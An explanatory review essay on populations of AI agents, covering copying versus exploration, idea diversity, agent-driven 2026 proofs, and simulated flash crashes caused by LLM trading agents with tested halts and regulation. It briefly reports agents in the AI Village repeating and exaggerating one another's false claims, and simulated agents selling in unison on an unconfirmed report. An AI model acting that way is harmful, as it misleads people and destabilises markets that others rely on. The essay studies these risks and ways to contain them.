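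Simulations of societies normally leave out spam, hidden owners and changing instructions, but an open population of agents is likely to have all three. Observing such a population shows how much these things can matter, but rarely separates their effects. The change in heartbeat frequency and the flood of comments from four accounts both happened on 5 February. Around that date, the share of posts that received any comment dropped from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to a surge in posts after the heartbeat change, but a before-and-after comparison cannot confirm this because so much else was happening at the time.

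The operator of such a network could remove much of this uncertainty. It could have each agent's software record whether a heartbeat or the owner's instruction triggered a post, which would replace guesses based on timing. It could also show randomly chosen agents a feed in random order. If heavy tails come mainly from the feed, those agents' comments should be spread much more evenly.

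## Whether agent populations produce innovation

Agents on Moltbook wrote about new religions and governments, but unusual posts alone do not show innovation. A testable definition requires a solution or practice that is new to the population, is useful by a measure the researchers chose beforehand, and is kept or built on by agents. The specialised jobs in Project Sid, for example, were new to the village and lasted, but that alone does not show that the village worked better.

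Popularity is a poor measure of usefulness. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, describes tourists who choose between restaurants knowing only how many guests each one has. The chance that a newcomer picks a restaurant with *n* guests is proportional to

(*n* + 1)^α

Suppose one restaurant has nine guests and another has four. If α = 1, a newcomer has a 67% chance of picking the busier one. If α = 2, which means that people copy common choices disproportionately often, the chance is 80%. In Jansson's simulation of five restaurants, this kind of copying made one restaurant dominant even though the model doesn't represent the food. A practice that spreads through a population of AI agents may likewise be no better than the alternatives.

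### Exploring and copying

An agent that wants a better solution can try something untested or copy the best solution it sees. Copying is quicker, but a group in which everyone copies stops finding anything new. A small search problem with two peaks shows the trade-off. There are ten possible solutions in a row:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
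| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Agent A starts on the lower peak, at position 3. Agent D starts at position 7, near the foot of the higher peak, and agents B, C, E and F start at position 1. In each round, an agent copies its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour has a higher score. Otherwise it looks one step to either side and moves if that raises its score. The table gives the average score of the six agents when each sees all the others, when they form a ring in alphabetical order and see only the agents next to them, and when they work separately.

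| Round | Fully connected | Ring | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 |

In the fully connected group, everyone copies A in the first round, so D abandons the slope that leads to the higher peak. In the ring, A's solution spreads more slowly. By the time it reaches D's neighbours, D has climbed to a score of 7, and the others then copy D.

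The ring spreads the best solution among the agents, but it does not find that solution any sooner, since D reaches the top in round 3 with or without the ring. The ring can also do worse than separate agents. If D starts at position 6, it immediately copies a neighbour at position 1 and the whole ring ends up on the lower peak, whereas D alone would have climbed the higher one.

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, the working paper version of a 2007 article by Lazer and Friedman, reports the same pattern in a larger simulation in which less successful agents imitate more successful ones. On complex problems, networks that spread information efficiently did better in the short run but worse in the long run.

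Later research has qualified this result. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that sparse networks do better when members copy the most successful person, but well-connected ones do better when members follow the most common solution, because a majority rule keeps one early leader from drawing everyone in. De Marzo and colleagues found that many language model agents follow majorities, so the case for sparse networks may be weaker for them. The effect of network structure also depends on the type of exploration. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave people in 16-person networks a complex problem to solve. Dense clusters led them to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories.

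### Groups of language models in a crafting game

Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, tested how connections affect language model agents. The agents played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Some of the game's 720 items require discoveries from separate lines of work. For example, a player can make wool only after finding both scissors and sheep.

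Each agent started with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 attempts to make as many items as possible. Alone, a GPT-3.5 Turbo agent did about as well as a program that combined items at random, and a Llama 2 agent made only six items on average.

Nisioti and colleagues compared two kinds of group, each with six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. In one, every agent saw which combinations all the others had tried and whether they had worked. In the other, the agents worked in three pairs and sometimes visited another pair for 50 steps. The two kinds of group did equally well, because the agents were slow to use what others had found. The changing pairs did better only when the program gave each agent everything its current partners had made. The paper gives the groups' scores only in plots, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

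The comparison between networks is fair because both groups had six agents and the same number of attempts. The claim that groups outperform single agents is weaker because six agents had 1,200 attempts in total to a single agent's 200, and the program pooled their discoveries. Giving one agent 1,200 attempts, or pooling the discoveries of six agents that never shared anything, would show how much of the gain came from interaction.

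The agents also relied on knowledge from training. In an easy version of the game, where they had to make one specified item, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 90% of the time with the normal item names and 50% when random strings replaced those names. Nisioti and colleagues did not test whether the models had memorised the game's recipes.

### Similar ideas from different models

A group can explore widely only if its members start with different ideas. If all six agents in the two-peak problem start at position 1, they end up on the lower peak no matter how they are connected. Using several language models may not provide this variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions.

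One study asked 25 models the same 100 questions, 50 times each. A program represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and scored the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, although both were versions of Qwen.

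Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers need a better comparison. Answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score as similar even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this using the original answers from 43 of the models in the wider study:

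| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| To the same question, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| To the same question, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 61% |

Most of the apparent similarity may therefore come from answering the same question, but high scores are still two to three times as common as for different ideas. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that answers to different questions are not a matched baseline.

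Reading the answers gives more direct evidence of sameness. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, compared with 90.2% in the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that these answers form two clusters, river and weaver, but they don't dispute that the river dominates. They compared time with 11 other topics they chose and found that answers about time were among the least varied.

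Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers, and the river is a very old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that the most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

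### Whether discussion narrows ideas

The models in these two studies never interacted, so their similarity cannot show what discussion does to ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied groups that discussed a topic and then wrote a research proposal. For each type of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly with DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct ideas a set of texts contains. Fifty identical proposals would score 1, and fifty completely different ones would score 50. When human experts judged which of two sets was more varied, the score matched their judgment 87% of the time.

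Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. Groups with a senior leader were about as uniform as groups without assigned roles. Seniority alone does not explain the difference, because senior characters produced more variety than junior ones when all agents discussed the topic as equals. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy.

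Larger groups added little variety. The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 1.03 per agent with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. But each discussion ended in one proposal regardless of group size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

The best evidence that interaction narrows ideas comes from experiments that varied when agents could read one another's work. Groups whose members first wrote down their ideas alone began with much more variety than groups that started with open discussion. Splitting a group into subgroups also helped. Variety recovered midway through the discussion, and there was more criticism in the later rounds. Within a single discussion, however, proposals became less alike over time, so a group can elaborate on its chosen direction while different groups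 keep choosing similar directions.

Innovation requires ideas that are useful as well as varied. DeepSeek-V3 rated the interdisciplinary experts' proposals slightly higher than the junior groups' (8.50 versus 7.88 out of 10). A language model's rating of an untested proposal is weak evidence of usefulness, especially when the same model wrote the proposal.

### The research runs of 2026

Mathematics has a much stricter measure of usefulness, because a computer can check a proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a new, software-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth.

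OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the agents. They ran on an unreleased model, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and could send messages only within their own group. Staff gave different groups different versions of each problem, so some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth while others tried to disprove it. Staff also encouraged groups to try different approaches.

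About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to solve a related problem on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to combine the most useful insights from the separate groups and put them in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents given these prompts found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

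This sequence meets all three parts of the definition because later agents built on the Euler result. But the population did not organise itself. People chose the problems, separated the groups, moved the agents and decided when to share results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* similarly describes autonomous agents working under the direction of mathematicians.

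The agents seem to have spent most of their effort working alone. In the Navier–Stokes work, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a language model generates), or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about three an hour on average. Keeping groups apart and combining their results later resembles Nisioti and colleagues' changing pairs. This is consistent with the idea that limited contact protects exploration, but OpenAI did not run a more connected population for comparison.

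Nor does OpenAI report a comparison with separate agents. A proof needs to be found only once, so many independent attempts could be enough. Suppose that each agent working alone has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%

The chance would be lower if the agents all tended to try the same approach. Interaction could then help by leading them to try different approaches, or by combining partial results that no single agent would have found. It could also hurt, as in the ring where D copied a neighbour too early.

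A fair test would give separate agents the same model, tools, starting material and total computing as the connected population. Matching the number of agents is not enough, because agents that read messages may also use more computing. Kim and colleagues found that the average gain from teams was about zero when they matched budgets, though on much easier tasks. The test would also need several runs with separate agents and several with connected ones.

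That would be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the solution in the millions of dollars. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, each Navier–Stokes run would cost about $6.5 million. Starting with the Euler problem would be cheaper, since it needed only 100 agents.

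How independently OpenAI's agents found the method is also disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that its model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, although the full Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute affects who deserves credit for the method, but the proof was still new to the agents that found it unless they had received the method from outside.

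### Building a proof from a plan

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a different kind of task, in which the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to translate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. The agents began with a blueprint from Axiom. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

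Most of this work translated known mathematics, but some of it was new. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for one of the required theorems, and a way around it. People and agents share the credit for the repair. According to 虎嗅网, it was a new theorem that came from work with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and built on a theory Solomon published in 1976.

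Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how agents can build on one another's work without much conversation. The agents used a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build it, the platform keeps all the mathematical statements in one shared tree and tracks which depend on which. An agent can use a result as soon as another has proved it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says Claude proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Because so little was discarded, the work looks more like carrying out a plan than searching through many competing ideas.

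The Lean checker also prevents a common failure in which agents repeat and exaggerate one another's false claims, as they did in the AI Village. Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter how many agents believe it, but few other fields have such a reliable test.

韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a related system by a team led from Tsinghua University that has formalised four theorems on the way to the same classification. It runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole proof one at a time. This arrangement was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. The comparison measures speed, so it cannot show whether interacting agents have ideas that separate agents would miss.

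### Open-ended evolution and artificial life

Each of these projects had a fixed goal. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, argue that fixed tasks and narrow measures suppress innovation. They want simulations in which agents and their environment keep changing each other, so that new roles, norms and institutions can develop without a predetermined end. They also value unpredictability.

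Some researchers go further and propose populations of language model agents as a basis for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems. These agents can adapt to one another through their memories. Complex behaviour in older artificial life programs was often hard to interpret, but language model agents communicate in ordinary language, so researchers can read their messages or ask them why they acted. This is an advantage, even if an agent's stated reasons are not always reliable.

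The main objection is that what looks new may only be recombined training data. This could also explain the loans and political bargains in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds. The objection is strong for the religions on Moltbook, because there is no measure of usefulness by which to tell a discovery from a familiar story with new names.

Recombination can still produce innovation. Nisioti and colleagues point out that people also innovate largely by modifying and combining what already exists. The objection is much weaker for a proof that solves an open problem, because the solution could not simply have been copied from older texts. In less exact fields, researchers could compare connected agents with separate ones in invented worlds whose rules appear in no training data.

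Unpredictability is a poor substitute for such a test, because prices in Brock and Hommes's market can fluctuate chaotically forever without a better trading rule emerging. The clearest innovations of 2026 came from the kind of predefined task that Chen, Badshah and colleagues criticise, which suggests that a strict goal can help agents recognise a useful discovery. But open-ended evolution would require a population to keep finding new problems worth solving, and OpenAI's staff chose the problems for its agents.

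## Measures to keep agent populations stable

OpenAI's staff could separate groups of agents or stop them at any time, but nobody controls all the agents that trade in a market, so measures to keep such a population stable have to work through the brokers, exchanges and regulators that each see part of it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses a simulated market to test halts, slower decisions, mixtures of models and limits on who acts on the news. Other ideas, such as a separate economy for AI agents, remain proposals.

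### How many similar agents cause a crash

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) trade. Each model managed 300 shares and faced each of 108 market situations three times. The situations differed in the stock, the recent price change, whether the shares had already lost 3%, and whether there was an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation.

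When they saw the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. When only the price moved, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its shares were already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

These frequencies became the rules for up to 800 simulated agents. Each agent held 300 shares and made a trading decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Net selling lowered the price, and value traders pushed it back towards a fundamental value of $100 by buying 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below that value. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times. Without agents, a false report lowered the price by only 0.1%.

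| DeepSeek agents | Runs that crashed after a false report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

The speed of selling matters more than the number of shares. If others sell *s* shares per second, the value traders can match them only once the price has fallen by about *s*/80 dollars. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, which implies a fall of $2.50, close to the simulated 2.6%. Three hundred agents hold only 90,000 shares, but nearly all of them sell within four minutes, so they sell about 350 shares per second, which implies a fall of about $4.40. The simulated fall is larger because groups of agents sell their whole positions at about the same time, and each sale moves the price up to five times as much once the market is volatile.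 When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did every time.

The threshold also depends on the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although to have the same effect, those 1,500 accounts would all have to trade the same stock and react like the same model.

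In most runs, the agents followed a table of measured frequencies instead of a live model. As a check, Wang and Saxena had Luna make every decision in the ten minutes after the report. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as with the table.

### Halts and slower clocks

A halt interrupts the loop in which falling prices cause more sales, and gives buyers time to respond. Wang and Saxena tested three controls outside the language model, along with the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks:

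- **Order freeze:** software blocks the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- **Loss limit:** an agent has to stop trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and can never hold more than 300 shares.
- **Second source:** an agent may act on a report only if another source confirms it.
- **Exchange pause:** the price must stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

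They also added two shocks that did not involve news: a gradual sale of 120,000 shares, and a sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, similar to the one in 2010. The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | False report | Gradual sale | Rapid sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
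| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All except exchange pause | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with a false report. The agents' sales took four minutes to arrive, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. The order freeze worked better because it responded to a smaller and faster fall.

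The freeze may work less well in a real market than in the simulation, where it stops the agents while the value traders keep buying. A freeze that stops buyers as well as sellers could make a fall worse, as happened when trading programs paused in 2010. Another drawback is that the freeze also triggers in calm markets, where it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times per hour on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

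The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what an agent does when it reaches the limit. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the position after a 3% loss instead of stopping the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales did the same to others. A stop-loss protects its owner from a small fall, but when many agents use one, their sales create positive feedback.

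Adrian (2026) warns that circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets. Some members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, an advisory group, worried that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

Having agents decide less often helps for a similar reason. The rapid sale lowered the price by 35.9% when agents decided every minute, 24.6% when they decided every two minutes, and 17.3% when they decided every four minutes. McCaul also found that a longer interval between votes makes a voting population more stable.

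But slower agents are safe only if they don't all act at once. Under the simulation's price formula, 400 agents reacting to the false report in the same second would lower the price by about $45. Giving each agent its own interval of one to ten minutes spread their decisions out, and 400 agents then crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Slowing agents down may also require a common rule, because an owner whose agent sells early in a crash gets a better price than one whose agent waits.

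### Diversity of models

Mixing models reduces collective error only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, as Ross and colleagues showed with their error floor. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, the correlation is about 0.68.

A market with a mixture of all three models crashed after the false report as often as one with DeepSeek alone, in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. Mixing the models did not help because all three responded to the report by selling.

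Mixing did help when the models reacted differently. The rapid sale lowered the price by 12.8% with the mixture, compared with 17.3% with DeepSeek alone, 10.8% with Gemini alone and 9.2% with Luna alone, so a market of only Luna agents was safer than the mixture. The mixture's result is close to the average of the other three, 12.4%, which means that mixing diluted DeepSeek's tendency to sell after a fall but did not make the agents' errors cancel out.

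Diversity can also make a market less stable. Wang and Saxena gave agents five investor personalities, including a cautious retiree and a momentum trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, crashes after a false report fell to 4% of runs because some personalities held on to their shares. But among Luna agents, the momentum traders set off gradual selling when prices fell. This caused a crash in every run with 400 Luna agents, compared with none when all the agents had the same prompt.

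Models that start out different may also converge, as they did in Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets. Members of the Bank of England group noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause firms to fail together even when they use different models.

### Limits on connection

If agents form groups with few links between them, a shock in one group may not reach the others, as with May's separate blocks of species. Wang and Saxena limited how many agents acted on the false report, though they did not divide their market into groups. When the report reached only half of the agents, a population of 200 never caused a crash, but a population of 400 always did. When the second-source rule failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The limit helps only if the number of agents that still react stays below the threshold.

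Agents can also remain linked through the price. In the simulation, the second-source rule removed the effect of the false report but not that of the two large sales, because every agent could see the price fall. Cutting links can even do harm, and the breakdown of arbitrage between markets may have done so in the 2010 crash.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose limits on a larger scale. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its *permeability* is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to develop by default, and worry that a flash crash could spread from it to the human economy.

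One proposal is a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money under some human supervision. Suppose agents hold the equivalent of $1 billion in this currency, and the exchange allows at most $10 million of withdrawals a day. However fast the agents trade with one another, they can move no more than $10 million a day into ordinary markets. But the limit could cause a run if the agents expect a crash, because each would try to withdraw its money before the others did.

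Tomašev and colleagues also propose tamper-evident digital credentials that record an agent's identity and past conduct. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might ban transactions with unregistered agents. There would be too many transactions for people to check alone, so other AI agents would have to help supervise them. To limit inequality, each user could receive the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power, although more capable agents might still bid more effectively.

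The main difficulty is that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to buy things from people and ordinary businesses. No single company or government can decide how permeable the economy is, since that results from everyone's choices. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A separate currency would also do little about the agents that already trade ordinary shares.

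### Layers of aggregation

A layer between agents and the market could combine their orders before any reach the exchange. If one agent wants to sell 300 shares and another wants to buy 300, the layer can match them without moving the market price. This works badly when all the agents want to sell, because combining their orders leaves the total unchanged.

The layer could instead pass on only part of the total. McCaul showed that such layers stabilise a population but make its responses weaker and slower, though he did not test them on language model agents. If each layer passed on 80% of the sales it received, it would take seven layers to cut the sales of 400 agents below what 100 agents would normally sell. The agents would then also make only about a fifth of the sales that true bad news might justify.

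Delay alone would not prevent the crash. If every order waited 28 minutes for approval, the orders would still arrive at the same rate, only later. An approval layer that runs on the same language model as the agents might also approve their mistake.

### Regulation under deep uncertainty

Regulators rarely know in advance how many similar agents a market can absorb. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) proposes three principles for such cases.

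The first measure is to intervene early and at scale. If a widely used trading tool has a flaw, regulators may have to act before the full harm occurs, and at every firm that uses it. Manual checks may be too slow, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks.

A second measure is to keep revising the rules as new information arrives. Kolt and colleagues prefer broad standards to detailed rules that try to anticipate every situation. But broad standards may not specify what evidence should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what information would lead the EU to add a system to the high-risk list in its AI Act.

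The third measure is to act on weaker evidence when harm could spread quickly. Kolt and colleagues argue that the harm from delay multiplies in such cases, while the burden of early precautions only adds up. If the harm doubles every week, waiting five weeks makes it 32 times as large, but five weeks of precautions are only five times the burden of one. Regulators might therefore tighten safety standards after worrying interim test results, without waiting for the final ones. The argument does not apply to harm that stays local, so whether it applies depends mainly on how closely an AI system is connected to other systems.

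One objection is that complexity theory yields advice too general to act on. This is true of much of *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), which recommends steering systems away from "harmful attractors" without explaining how a regulator would recognise one. Kolt and colleagues give more specific advice, since regulators can find out how many accounts use the same model and whether interim tests have found a dangerous ability. But they set no numerical threshold, and they acknowledge that applying the principles to particular settings needs further work.

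The simulated market is a good test of this objection. An order freeze and a stop-loss are both automatic, act early and can cover every agent, so the principles support using both. But the freeze prevented the crash, while the stop-loss caused a collapse. Regulators would have needed a model of the market to choose between them. Paz recommends testing policies in simulations before adopting them, which would have identified the better control here.

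### Rules and guidance in 2026

Some of the necessary rules predate language model agents. Wang and Saxena note that US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. But none of the 15 academic designs for AI trading agents they examined described a halt that works without the language model. Commercial products may have better controls.

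The main international guidance of 2026 came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. Its final report in October set out 12 sound practices for financial institutions (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). The June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the FSB's decisions are not legally binding. The law firm Orrick (2026) says the FSB did not design the draft practices for the risks of frontier AI models, though some would help with those risks.

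In November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority issued guidance for firms that develop or deploy AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale, and that firms must consider which of these activities require authorisation. Hong Kong's securities regulator has announced plans for its own guidance, according to *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026).

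Guidance for individual firms can't easily limit the number of similar agents in a market, because no firm knows how many its competitors run. The guidance could still require an order freeze, which a firm can apply knowing only the market price. But the freeze would have to cover most agents. If it covered half of 400 agents, the other 200 could still cause a crash.

Market-wide controls are at an earlier stage. In January, a UK parliamentary committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" to AI, as Computer Weekly reported. The Bank of England rejected the criticism in April and said it was already running simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a Bank deputy governor said human approval of every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank was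 still exploring whether markets need a kill switch for faulty AI models, and whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

The Bank is also a partner in *Project Logos* (2026), in which central banks simulate a market with language model portfolio managers. The project aims to find out what makes the agents act alike and to test interventions that might change their behaviour.
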